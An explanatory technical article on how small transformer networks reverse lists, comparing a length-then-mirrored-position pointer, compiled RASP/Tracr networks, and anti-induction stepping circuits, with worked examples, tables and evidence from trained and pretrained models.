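# How small transformers reverse a sequence by attending to the mirrored position

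## The reversal task and the transformer parts it uses

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be letters, digits, pieces of words or special marks, and computes an output at each position. Current language models are transformers. Their central operation is attention, which lets one position draw information from others. Large transformers are hard to study from the inside, so Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, began with the simplest models they could find, of two layers or fewer, and tried to work out from the weights what each one computes. Other researchers train networks of about that size on tasks that a short program could solve, so they can compare the network with an exact answer.

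In the reversal task, the network receives a list of items and must produce the same items in the opposite order. The items themselves do not change, so the only difficulty is finding which input item belongs at each output position, and this depends on the length of the list. A trained network might compute the correct position, step backward through the list from each item to its left neighbour, or store a separate set of answers for every list length in its training data.

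### One list, two formats

The list G, C, K, A, P has length n = 5, where n counts only the items the network must reverse, not any start, end or separator tokens. Positions start at 0, so G is at position 0 and P is at position 4. The correct output is P, A, K, C, G.

In the same-length format the network reads the whole list and writes all its outputs at once, output i at position i. Position 0 holds G on the way in and must give P on the way out. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, trained networks in this format on lists of 0 to 100 items from an alphabet of 100 symbols. The source position, meaning the input position whose token the network must copy, follows from a count. The last item stands at position n − 1 and belongs at output place 0. Each further output place takes an item one position further left, so output place i has its source at

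source = n − 1 − i.

In a sequence of length n, with places counted from 0, the mirrored position of output place i is n − 1 − i. For output place 1 in the example, it is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, which holds A. Weiss and colleagues draw the pattern for the word "hey" as a three-by-three grid. Each row is an output place, with a mark in the column of its source, and the marks form a diagonal from top right to bottom left. In RASP, their small programming language whose operations correspond to transformer layers, the whole reversal program is one line built around this formula.

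In the decoder format, the network predicts one token at a time from everything to its left, as a language model does. The full sequence for the example is G C K A P | P A K C G, where the bar is the separator token. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a small transformer on such sequences with n fixed at 16. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) poses the same task with a written instruction to reverse the words that follow, then the words, then the answer.

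The indexing needs some care here, because the network predicts each token one position before the place where that token will stand. The separator is at position n, which is 5 in the example, and the prediction made there is the first output, P. Counting output steps from 0, step t therefore happens at position p = n + t. Its source is n − 1 − t, as before. Replacing t by p − n gives the source in terms of the position that does the predicting:

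source = 2n − 1 − p.

At position 6 in the example this is 10 − 1 − 6 = 3, which is A again.

A third arrangement, the encoder-decoder of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), has two stacks of layers. The first reads the list, and the second writes the answer token by token, using an extra attention step to draw on the first stack's output. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) studied elementary string operations in this arrangement in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*. *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (2023) trained all three kinds of network to reverse strings of 10 to 37 tokens.

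### Why no fixed offset works

The offset is the distance between the attending position and the position it attends to. Some attention patterns need only one offset. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) sets the weights of such a pattern by hand so that each position attends to the token a chosen number of places back, whatever that token is.

Plain copying suits this kind of pattern. In the same-length format the offset for copying is 0. In the decoder format step t happens at position n + t and needs the item at position t, so the offset is n at every step, five places back each time for a five-item list. (It does differ between a list of five and a list of six, so copying lists of mixed lengths is not quite trivial either. Within one list it never moves.)

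In reversal the offset changes at every step. In the same-length format the source lies (n − 1 − i) − i places to the right, which is n − 1 − 2i, with a negative number meaning places to the left. In the decoder format it lies (n + t) − (n − 1 − t) places to the left, which is 2t + 1. The 2 appears in both because the position that writes moves one place right while the source moves one place left. For the example:

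| Output place | Token | Source position | Same-length: writing position | Same-length: offset to the right | Decoder: writing position | Decoder: offset to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | K | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | C | 1 | 3 | −2 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | G | 0 | 4 | −4 | 9 | 9 |

No offset occurs twice in a column. A pattern that always attends three places back would get only A right in the decoder format, and any other fixed offset would give at most one correct source per list. With Gopalani and Hu's sixteen items, copying needs an offset of 16 throughout, while reversal needs every odd offset from 1 to 31.

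Reversal is not much harder to learn than copying. Gopalani and Hu found that training on both tasks stalled only briefly before the network reached the solution, and that the stall and its side effects were somewhat milder for copying. Their lists were all the same length, though, so each output position took its token from the same input position in every example. For lists longer than those in training, the theory in *Born a Transformer* (2025) predicts that forward and reverse copying are equally hard.

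The two decoder formulas use different information. The source position, 2n − 1 − p, depends on the length n, which is also the position of the separator. The offset, 2t + 1, depends only on t, the number of tokens already written. Since t = p − n, a network that has its own position p and either n or t can compute the other. A decoder that finds its source by position needs n or t because p alone does not determine the source. At position 7, for example, the source is position 2 when the list has five items and position 4 when it has six. An error of one in n moves the source by two places in this format and by one place in the same-length format.

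In the same-length format, the source position and the offset both depend on the sequence length n, so the network needs to determine n whichever one it uses. The exception is a network trained on only one length, because n is then constant. In *Tutorial 6 (JAX): Transformers and Multi-Head Attention*, Lippe trained a transformer on lists of exactly sixteen digits, where the source for position i is always 15 − i. One layer with a single attention head reached 100% accuracy on 10,000 test lists.

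A start token in front of the list moves every token one position to the right. G is then at position 1, P at position 5 and, in the decoder format, the separator at position 6. The source for output place i becomes n − i instead of n − 1 − i, and step t of the decoder happens at position p = n + 1 + t. In terms of the writing position p, the source changes from 2n − 1 − p to 2n + 1 − p. The source and the writing position both move by one, so the offsets between them stay the same. Numbering positions from 1, as Gopalani and Hu do, changes the formulas in the same way, and an instruction of k tokens before the list moves every position by k.

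### What the network has to work with

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and keeps one running vector for each position. Elhage and colleagues call these running vectors the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the results of all earlier layers.

An attention head is the part that moves information between positions. From the residual stream at every position it computes three vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The attention score s(i, j), which decides how strongly position i attends to position j, is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j (usually divided by a constant that depends on the size of the vectors). The softmax function then turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add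 up to 1:

weight(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)).

To get its output at position i, the head averages all the values using these weights and multiplies the result by another matrix. A layer may contain several heads, which work independently and each add their output to the stream.

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly 1 to one position. If the source in the five-item list scores 3 higher than each of the other four positions, its weight is about 83%. With a gap of 10, it is 99.98%. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) states more generally that a pattern confined entirely to the chosen positions needs a gap that grows without limit. In practice, a network can work with less concentrated attention. Lippe's head put most of its weight on the mirrored position and some on the positions next to it, and every output was correct. He attributes the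 spread to neighbouring positions having similar encodings.

A head's queries and keys determine where it attends, while its values and output matrix determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues treat these as separate circuits. In the example, a head that finds its source purely by position attends from output place 1 to position 3. If position 3 held Z instead of A, the attention weights would be the same, but the head would copy Z. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* gives a construction in which position information alone determines the attention pattern. A head can also match on the tokens themselves, and its attention may then move when the letters change. Changing the letters while keeping the length fixed is therefore one way to tell the two kinds of head apart.

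The feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), usually follows the attention heads in each layer and applies the same small network to each position separately. Weiss and colleagues match it with the elementwise operations of RASP, such as subtracting two numbers at the same position. If the residual stream at position 1 already contains both the length 5 and the position 1, an MLP can compute the mirrored position, 3. Only attention can bring in the length from elsewhere in the sequence.

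A causal mask stops each position from attending to later ones, usually by setting their scores to a very large negative number before the softmax. The decoder format uses one so that the network can't use the tokens it is about to predict. The mask doesn't hinder reversal at the writing positions, because every source lies to their left. It does limit the list positions: at position 1 only G and C are available, so the stream there can't reflect how many items are still to come. Length information first becomes available at the separator. Networks for the same-length format don't use a causal mask, because it would make the task impossible for half the list. In the example, output places 0 and 1 need positions 4 and 3, which the mask would block.

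Attention on its own ignores order. Lippe points out that without position information, swapping two input tokens swaps the corresponding outputs. An unmasked network without position information therefore cannot reverse a sequence. If G and C swap places at the start of the example, the outputs at positions 3 and 4 should change, but the network would swap the outputs at positions 0 and 1.

The position encoding gives attention information about token order. An absolute encoding marks each position, often by adding a vector for position 0, 1, 2 and so on to the token vector. A relative encoding marks the distance between two positions and typically acts on the attention scores. Encodings differ in how easily they express a mirrored lookup. With ordinary numbering, an absolute encoding gives position 7 the same vector whether the list has five items or six, although the source is position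 2 for five items and position 4 for six. A relative encoding can mark a distance of five places or three, but the head still has to select between them. *Position Coupling* (2024) avoids much of this difficulty by pairing the position numbers of each answer token and its source.

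## The view that the network computes the length, then the mirrored position

On the first of the three accounts, a trained network follows the formula n − 1 − i step by step. It finds the length, subtracts to get the mirrored position, and copies the item at that position. The letters play no part until the copying step. Weiss and colleagues make the strongest case for this account. They wrote the procedure as a RASP program, used the program to work out how large a network would have to be, and found that a trained network of that size reversed lists with 99.99% accuracy.

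### The program on a five-item list

RASP programs operate on whole sequences. For the list G, C, K, A, P, a program starts with the tokens and their positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which RASP calls indices. Elementwise operations work within one position, and two other operations, select and aggregate, move information between positions. Select compares a key from every position with a query from every position and marks the pairs that pass a test, such as equality. Aggregate then gives each position the average of the values at the positions selected for it.

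Reversal takes four lines:

```
select_all = select(1, 1, ==)
length     = 1 / aggregate(select_all, indicator(indices == 0))
flip       = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse    = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

The first line compares 1 with 1 for every pair of positions, so it marks every pair. The second line computes the length using aggregate, which can only average. Averaging a 1 from every position would give 1 for a list of any length, so the program puts a 1 at position 0 and a 0 everywhere else. For a list of five items, the average of 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 is 1/5. Every position receives this number, and the program divides 1 by it to get the length, 5.

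The third line subtracts each position's index, and then 1, from the length. Position 0 gets 5 − 0 − 1 = 4, position 1 gets 3, and so on down to 0.

| Position | Token | Indicator of position 0 | Average | Length | Mirrored position | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | G | 1 | 1/5 | 5 | 4 | P |
| 1 | C | 0 | 1/5 | 5 | 3 | A |
| 2 | K | 0 | 1/5 | 5 | 2 | K |
| 3 | A | 0 | 1/5 | 5 | 1 | C |
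| 4 | P | 0 | 1/5 | 5 | 0 | G |

The mirrored positions act as queries and the plain indices as keys. Select marks the pairs where the two are equal, which gives the matrix called flip, with a row for each output place and a column for each input position:

| Output place | 0 (G) | 1 (C) | 2 (K) | 3 (A) | 4 (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
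| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last line uses the matrix to fetch the tokens. Letters can't be meaningfully averaged, but each row marks exactly one position, so RASP passes that position's token through unchanged. Because no line contains a particular length, the same four lines work when the list has a sixth item. The average becomes 1/6, and the mirrored positions run from 5 to 0.

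Weiss and colleagues find the size of the matching transformer by tracing which operations depend on which others. Each aggregate becomes an attention head, which must be in a later layer than anything it depends on. In the reversal program, the averaging step depends only on positions, so it can go in the first layer. The division and subtraction are elementwise, so they go in that layer's MLP. The copying head must go in the second layer because its queries contain the length, which isn't available at any position until the first layer has finished. The transformer therefore needs two layers with one head each, and the second layer's MLP is unused.

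### From the program to weights

Weiss and colleagues cover the architecture but leave the weights outside the scope of their paper. For reversal, the weights are not hard to construct. Suppose the residual stream at each position has separate channels for the token, the position number, the square of the position number, the constant 1, and an indicator for position 0.

The first head doesn't need to attend to any particular position, so its query and key matrices can be all zeros. Every score is then 0, and softmax gives each of the five positions a weight of 1/5. The value matrix picks out the indicator channel, so the head writes 1/5 into the residual stream at every position.

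The MLP then has to turn 1/5 into 5. This step is not linear, but an MLP can compute a piecewise linear function that gives the exact length for a finite set of inputs, here 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to the longest list. These inputs get closer together as lists grow, so finding the length this way requires more precision. The averages for lists of five and six items differ by 1/30, while those for lists of 99 and 100 items differ by 1/9,900.

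The second head must attend from output place i to position q = n − 1 − i. Let k stand for the position of a key. A suitable score is the negative squared distance between the two numbers, which is 0 when k = q and falls away on both sides:

−(q − k)² = 2qk − k² − q².

The first two terms on the right can be written as a dot product. If the key holds the two numbers k and k², and the query holds 2q and −1, their dot product is 2qk − k². The missing term, −q², is the same for every key. Adding the same number to every score multiplies all the exponentials in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides by their sum. The attention weights are therefore exactly those of the squared distance, and they peak at k = q. A head of this kind is a scalar pointer, since it stores the target position as a single number. (Sinusoidal position encodings can give a score with its peak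 in the same place.)

For output place 1 in the example, q is 3:

| Position k | 0 (G) | 1 (C) | 2 (K) | 3 (A) | 4 (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, 2qk − k² | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Negative squared distance | −9 | −4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Attention weight | below 0.1% | 1% | 21% | 57% | 21% |

The two rows of scores differ by 9 (q²) at every position. The peak is correctly at the source but rather flat, since a neighbour scores only 1 less. Multiplying the query by 10 multiplies all the gaps by 10 and raises the weight on A to 99.99%.

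The length enters this construction linearly. The first number in the query is 2q = 2n − 2 − 2i, which the query matrix can form by adding three channels with the fixed coefficients 2, −2 and −2, so the subtraction doesn't need an MLP. The only squared quantity is k², which depends on the key's position and not on the length. The same weights work for every list for which the network has usable values of n, k and k².

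The pointer also works with a rough estimate of the length. If the stored length is 5.3 instead of 5, q for output place 1 is 3.3, and position 3 is still the nearest. Any error below one half leaves the peak on the correct item, although it narrows the gap to one neighbour. In the decoder format, where an error in n is doubled, the limit is one quarter.

Long lists also require more numerical precision. With 100 items, the source for output place 0 has a dot product of 9,801 and its neighbour has 9,800, so the head must preserve a difference of 1.

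### Tracr's version, with one-hot positions

In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. They could compile programs for every task that Weiss and colleagues had covered, including reversal, after rewriting a few to suit the compiler. By default, Tracr stores a quantity in one-hot form, as a row of slots with a 1 in the slot for the current value and 0 in the others. Counting from 0, position 3 in a sequence of five is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Each variable in the program has its own slots in the residual stream.

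Tracr computes a length with the same averaging trick, but it uses a start token in place of position 0. The compiler has a built-in block that counts how many positions a selector marks. The block's head attends to the start token and to all w marked positions, with a value of 1 for the start token and 0 for the rest. The average is 1/(1 + w), and the MLP that follows computes w from it. To get the length, a program marks every item. In the example, the head then outputs 1/6, and the MLP converts this to 5.

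With one-hot inputs, the subtraction becomes a lookup. The first part of the MLP identifies which pair of values is present, and the second part outputs the stored answer for that pair. For lists of up to five items, pairing the lengths 1 to 5 with the output places 0 to 4 gives 25 entries, ten of which can never occur because the place lies beyond the end of the list. Lindner and colleagues accept such unused entries. Their compiler works out a set that is sure to contain every value that can occur, but sometimes also contains values that never do.

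This layer comes close to a different account of reversal, the length table, because it stores a separate answer for each pair of length and output position, even though those answers come from the formula n − 1 − i. The compiled network first finds the length explicitly, then looks up the source position. It has no entry for lists longer than the maximum set at compilation, whereas the scalar pointer has no such built-in limit.

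The copying head compares the one-hot target with the one-hot positions. A match scores 1 and anything else 0, and Tracr multiplies the scores by 100 before the softmax. The start token can then get a score of 50, so it receives attention only when nothing matches. All other non-matching positions score the same, however near they are to the source, whereas under the scalar pointer the source's neighbours always score closest to it.

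Tracr's main examples use attention without a causal mask. The compiler also supports masked attention, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the length program of Weiss and colleagues then gives wrong answers, because it has to attend to later tokens. Under a mask, position i averages over positions 0 to i only, so it computes a length of i + 1. The mirrored position becomes (i + 1) − 1 − i, which is 0 for every i, and the output for the example is G, G, G, G, G. A decoder has to get the length n some other way, for instance from the position of the separator.

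Lindner and colleagues also compressed the residual stream of a compiled sorting model into fewer dimensions, training only the projection. Sorting ends with the same step as reversal, in which a head moves tokens to a target position that earlier layers have computed. The compressed model stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs no longer closely matched those of the original (the average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). They traced the mismatch to the target position, which the compiled model stored one-hot and the compressed model appeared to store as a single number. This is one model and a reading of its activations, but it suggests that gradient descent can arrive at a numerical target position without one being specified.

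### Compiled reversers as tests with a known answer

A compiled network is useful for checking methods that search for circuits, meaning the components and connections that produce a given behaviour. Its correct circuit follows from the program, so researchers can compare a method's result with it, which they cannot do for an ordinary trained network.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a Tracr reverser in this way to test their search method, ACDC. Given 0, 3, 2, 1, the model returns 1, 2, 3, 0. It has three layers, one more than the count for the RASP program, probably because Tracr uses one MLP to recover the length and a second to look up the mirrored position. ACDC works backward from the output. At each connection, it replaces the signal with another and measures how much the output changes. If the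 change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection.

When Conmy and colleagues replaced the signal with zeros, ACDC recovered the reverser's circuit of 15 connections perfectly at every threshold above zero. When they replaced it with signals from a different input, ACDC did badly. They scored the methods by the area under a curve that weighs correct connections against false ones, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5. ACDC scored 0.200. Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over the network's components, scored 0.193, and a method that ranks components by their gradients scored 0.577. Conmy and colleagues write that ACDC beat both rivals on this task, which does not fit the figures in their table.

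The reversal program itself is a plausible cause. If the replacement input is another list of the same length, every signal about length and position is identical in the two runs. Swapping those signals changes nothing, so the search deletes connections that the circuit needs. The same problem arises when researchers use this kind of swapping to look for a length signal in a trained reverser. Using lists of different lengths avoids it.

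A second method did better. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a perfect score of 1.0 on four compiled models, including a reverser. But the test was easy. A compiled model does only one task, so the correct answer consisted of whichever parts of the attention heads wrote anything substantial into the residual stream, and a method that detects activity is likely to find them. Lindner and colleagues themselves regard success on compiled models as "a minimum bar" for a method. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two larger collections, one of 121 RASP programs and another of 86 whose weights are supposed to look more like those of trained networks.

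### A hand-written pointer that reverses words

The scalar pointer also exists in a working model. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent write transformer weights directly in code and forbade any training. The software could not fully enforce this rule, so the researchers later reran the agent's code on altered task data to see whether the weights changed. For Claude Opus 5.5, the agent behind the models they describe in detail, the weights stayed the same in 1,303 of 1,334 versions, and the other 31 could not be tested this way. Because the agent wrote these weights, they are not evidence of what training produces.

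One of the 17 tasks was word reversal. The model receives three words of three letters each, such as cat_dog_pig=, and must reverse the order of the words but not the letters within them, writing pig_dog_cat. The prompt always has the same length, with the equals sign at position 11.

The model has one layer, one head and no MLP. Each key is the position number, counted from 1, and the score is the negative squared distance between query and key. The head takes the single best position outright instead of applying softmax, so its attention has no spread to neighbours at all. At output step t, counted from 0, the query is

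9 + t − 8w,

where w is the number of four-character blocks (three letters and a separator) already written. The first four steps point to the ninth to twelfth characters of the prompt, the next four to the fifth to eighth, and the last three to the first three. The twelfth character is the equals sign, which the model treats as a separator.

The offset changes less often than when reversing single letters, because within a word the model is only copying. The source lies 3 places back throughout the first word and its separator, 11 places back for the next block, and 19 places back for the last word. The offset grows by 8 for each block, twice the block's width, just as it grows by 2 for each item in ordinary reversal.

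Because every prompt is equally long, the query depends only on the output position, and the constant 9 in the formula replaces a length calculation. The model is therefore evidence for the pointer but not for the step that finds n. Mehta and colleagues report 100% accuracy for all the Opus 5.5 runs on the exact, rule-based tasks, measured on 2,000 new examples that also had the fixed format.

Our knowledge of the mechanism comes from a 188-word description that Opus 5.5 wrote from the code. Mehta and colleagues tested such descriptions by giving them to fresh sessions of the agent, which rebuilt the models and again reached 100% on every rule-based task. Sessions without a description also reached 100%, so model size is better evidence about the descriptions than accuracy. On these tasks, models rebuilt from a description had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while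 models built without one had about 2,000 times as many.

A second model in the same work, which finds the smallest prime factor of a number, uses the pointer with softmax. Its score is 40 times the negative squared distance, and it always copies from five places back. It also chooses its output digits with an expanded form of the squared-distance score, 2dA − d², where A is the number it has computed and d is a candidate digit. These models therefore use the squared-distance score to reverse blocks, copy from a fixed offset, and pick the nearest digit.

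### What the view claims about trained networks

This view makes testable predictions. Before the copying head runs, the residual stream should contain the length or something that determines it. Replacing the letters without changing the length should not change where the copying head attends. Changing the stored length from 5 to 6 without changing the list should move the attention one position to the right, or two in the decoder format, at every output position where there is room. A network that steps from token to token should not show this shift.

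The networks that Weiss and colleagues trained on reversal support the copying step more strongly than the length step. The second head's attention matched `flip`, but the first head's attention did not match the program's uniform averaging. Zavoral and colleagues therefore describe the match as partial.

The constructions prove only that a transformer of a given size has some setting of its weights that reverses lists by this procedure. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) likewise use hand-built networks to study how a network could perform a task. They leave open how trained language models actually do it, although they expect their work to suggest hypotheses about those models.

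Many different sets of weights can carry out the same procedure, which is one reason for caution. For example, the network can get the length by averaging the position numbers in the first head, instead of using an indicator and a division. For the five-item list, the average is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/5 = 2, and twice this is 4, which is n − 1. The query then needs only 2(n − 1) − 2i, and the network does not need an MLP. A researcher who failed to find the reciprocal of the length in a trained network would therefore have ruled out only one way of computing the length.

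Training can also settle on a different procedure. The layer count from a RASP program is an upper bound. The sorting program from Weiss and colleagues compiles to two layers, but they found that networks with one layer averaged 99.0% accuracy. Attention in these networks was close to uniform. The networks apparently used the limited alphabet, counting how often each symbol occurred and working out from the counts which symbol belonged at each position, rather than computing a target position for each token as the program does.

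## The view that the network steps backward from token to token

In the decoder format, a network can also reverse a list by using what it has already written. For the list G, C, K, A, P, suppose the output so far is P, A. The next item is K, which is directly to the left of A in the input. A network that finds A in the list and copies its left neighbour gets K without knowing how long the list is or how many items it has written. Repeating the step gives C and then G. Finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token to its left is called anti-induction.

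### The circuit on a five-item list

The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, attends from every position to the one before it and copies the token there into the residual stream. Position 3 then holds its own token, A, and a record of the token before it, K. Since the offset is always 1, this head needs only a fixed-offset pattern.

The second head's query is the token at the writing position, and its keys are the tokens at that position and all earlier ones. The score is high where query and key match. The value at each position is the stored predecessor of the token there. At position 7, where the network has just written A, the head attends to the A at position 3 and copies its predecessor, K.

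| Writing position | Current token | Position attended to | Predecessor stored there | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | separator | 5 | P | P |
| 6 | P | 4 | A | A |
| 7 | A | 3 | K | K |
| 8 | K | 2 | C | C |
| 9 | C | 1 | G | G |
| 10 | G | 0 | start token | end token |

(The last row assumes a start token in front of the list, which the numbering leaves out.)

The first row is a special case because the network has not yet written an item to look up, so it has to find the end of the list another way. It can use the separator, which comes right after the last item. The previous-token head stores P there, so the second head only has to attend to its own position. This shortcut would fail if a few words of instruction stood between the list and the answer.

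In a stepping network, the second head at output step t attends 2t places back. This is one place to the right of the mirrored position, 2t + 1 places back, where the item it needs originally stood. A network that computes the mirrored position attends to that position itself. Changing a letter also distinguishes the two. If a researcher keeps P, A as the output so far but replaces the A in the list with Z, a positional head still copies K from position 2, while the stepping head no longer finds an A in the list.

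The circuit can't run in the same-length format because no position there holds an item just written. The models that Weiss and colleagues trained to reverse sequences used that format, so they must have worked differently.

### Why the network stores the neighbour first

Anti-induction is closely related to induction, a better-known circuit that copies a sequence forward. Suppose the network is repeating G, C, K, A, P in the original order and has just written G. An induction head attends to the list position whose stored predecessor is G, which is position 1, and copies the token there, C. Both circuits use the same first-layer head, but the second head uses the stored predecessor in its key in induction, to decide where to attend, and in its value in anti-induction, as the token to copy.

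A replication by Redwood Research, included in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), confirmed the forward version in two-layer networks without MLPs. The induction head's choice of position depended mainly on what the previous-token head had written into the keys. The researchers also replaced the induction head's attention scores with a simple rule that attended to exact matches and the first token. This recovered about 65% of the performance lost when the head is removed.

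The causal mask explains why the two circuits differ. A position can hold information only about itself and what lies to its left. The exact mirror image of induction would have K's position store its right neighbour, A, so that a later head could search for "the token followed by A" and copy K. Under the mask, K's position never receives anything from A. The pairing of K with A can only form at A's position, so the network has to store K there in an earlier layer and fetch it in a later one. (It could also look up the position number of the earlier A in one layer and attend one place to the left of it in the next, but that mixes stepping with a positional pointer.)

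Without an attention mask, a network can attend to both earlier and later tokens. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Every trained network had one dominant previous-token head and one dominant next-token head. When the left and right context supported different answers, removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the answer the right context supported, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards the answer the left context supported.

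*Copy Suppression* (2023) uses "anti-induction" in a second sense, for heads that find an earlier match and, instead of fetching the left neighbour, make the token that followed the match less likely.

### Anti-induction in small trained reversers

The best evidence that training produces this circuit comes from small decoders. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained networks to reverse lists of distinct numbers between 0 and 150. Training inputs had lengths up to 50, and test inputs had lengths from 51 to 150. The researchers then rewrote each network as a program in a dialect of RASP, deleted the lines that had little effect on the output, and replaced the rest with simple operations where they could.

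For a network with two layers and one head in each, the shortened program gave the same answer as the network, at every output position, on about 95% of lists. The program stores each token's predecessor in the first layer and matches on the current token in the second. A four-layer network gave a similar program, which does the matching in the third layer and agreed with its network 97 to 98% of the time. In both programs the second matching step works on tokens, and no line computes a length.

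The programs also show how the networks handle a complication that the simple circuit leaves out. At position 7, the current token A matches the A in the list at position 3, but it also matches itself. An ordinary previous-token head would have stored P at position 7, because the network wrote P just before A. The second head would then split its attention between the two matches and return K and P in equal parts. Forward copying doesn't have this problem because an induction head matches the current token against stored predecessors, and the predecessor stored at the current position is a different item.

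The trained networks avoid the tie by changing what the first head stores. Up to the separator, it stores the preceding token as usual, and after that it stores the separator. The false match at position 7 then contributes only a separator, so the second head returns K as the only list item. After the last item, G, the second head returns the start token and the separator, with no list item. The output matrix converts that combination into the end token in the two-layer network, and the last MLP does this in the four-layer network.

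This evidence comes only from networks that Huang and colleagues selected for doing best on longer lists. Across their tasks, the networks that failed on longer inputs were also hard to rewrite this way, so a network that reverses only lists of the trained lengths could use some other mechanism. The lists also contained no repeats, a condition that stepping requires.

### Repeated items

The list G, C, K, C, P reversed is P, C, K, C, G. In the output, K should follow the first C and G should follow the second. A rule that depends only on the current token must give the same answer both times, so it fails at least once. A circuit that stepped backward from token to token would attend to both Cs in the list and return a mixture of K and G.

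How often this matters depends on the alphabet and the length. If a list of ten items draws each one at random from 100 symbols, the chance that no symbol repeats is

(100 × 99 × … × 91) / 100¹⁰ ≈ 63%.

A list of twenty items drawn at random from 100 symbols has a 13% chance of containing no repeats, and a list of fifty has a chance of about three in ten million. With only two symbols, every list of three or more items has a repeat, so the rule of stepping backward from token to token is useless. Binary lists are therefore a good test of whether a network relies on that rule.

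A network can reduce the ambiguity by matching on two tokens instead of one. Huang and colleagues found this mechanism in networks trained to copy lists in their original order. Single symbols could repeat in these lists, but pairs of neighbouring symbols could not. One version, from earlier in training, adds the score for matching the current token to the score for matching the previous one, so that only a position matching both stands out. A later version combines the two tokens in an MLP before matching, but it is no more accurate.

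To reverse a list by pair matching, a network that has just written P and then A must find an A with P on its right. The mask prevents the A at position 3 from storing that P, so the match has to happen at the P at position 4. If two first-layer heads have stored the items one and two places back, position 4 holds P, A and K. The second-layer head can check the first two against what the network has just written and copy the third. The limit is higher but still exists, because two symbols form only four ordered pairs and any binary list of six or more items must repeat one.

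*Born a Transformer* formalises the difference between lists with and without repeats. It uses C-RASP[pos], a restricted relative of RASP in which a program can count how many earlier positions meet a condition and can refer to positions a bounded distance away, such as the previous one. The program cannot compare two arbitrary position numbers, so it cannot use the line of the RASP reversal program that selects position n − 1 − i. If a task has a C-RASP[pos] program, an existing theorem guarantees that a decoder with absolute position encodings, or none, will handle inputs longer than those in training, provided that training follows an idealised model. If no program exists, networks are expected to fail on longer inputs, based on experiments rather than a theorem.

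Such a program exists for reversing sequences without repeats. The published argument reuses the program for a single backward step and adds conditions for starting and stopping. It needs one more condition because of the self-match. After the network has written P and A, both "K A" and "P A" have occurred, so the one-step program would mark both K and P as correct. Counting only pairs that end before the separator fixes this, and C-RASP[pos] can express that condition, so the guarantee still holds.

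No C-RASP[pos] program can reverse sequences with repeated tokens. In the proof, two people each hold half of the sequence. If a task has a C-RASP[pos] program, they can find the answer by exchanging a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the length. But to reproduce an arbitrary list, one person must send the other essentially all of it, so the number of bits grows in proportion to the length.

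A network can still reverse lists with repeats up to some fixed length, for example by storing matching pairs of positions, but the theory predicts that the network must grow with the maximum length. The scalar pointer seems to be an exception because its weights don't depend on the length, but it needs more precision as the list gets longer. So the theory is better read as a prediction about what training will find than as proof that the pointer cannot work on lists of moderate length.

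### Pretrained language models find the right neighbour more easily

*Born a Transformer* mainly studies large language models, and it tests backward steps separately from whole reversals. In its retrieval tasks, a model receives a list followed by a query token from that list, and must return the query's left or right neighbour. The query occurs either once or several times in the list, and if it occurs several times, the task specifies the first or the last occurrence. These options give six retrieval tasks. In four other tasks, the model must copy a whole list forward or backward, with or without repeats.

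The researchers gave these tasks to Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion, both before and after instruction tuning. The lists contained 10 to 50 letters and digits, spaced so that the models read each character as a separate token. The prompts included solved examples, and the left and right versions of a task used the same lists. In every model and at every length, returning the right neighbour was easier than returning the left one, and forward copying was easier than reversal. The gap remained when the prompts contained only examples and no words such as "right" or "forward". Backward accuracy was higher in the larger and instruction-tuned models, but still lower than forward accuracy.

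A more practical test used histories from Git, a tool that records changes to software. Each model received 10 to 25 changes, newest first, and had to list them either in the same order or from oldest to newest. The Llama models listed the changes almost perfectly in the original order but did worse in reverse. The Qwen models scored 10% or less even on histories of five changes, and the researchers left these models out.

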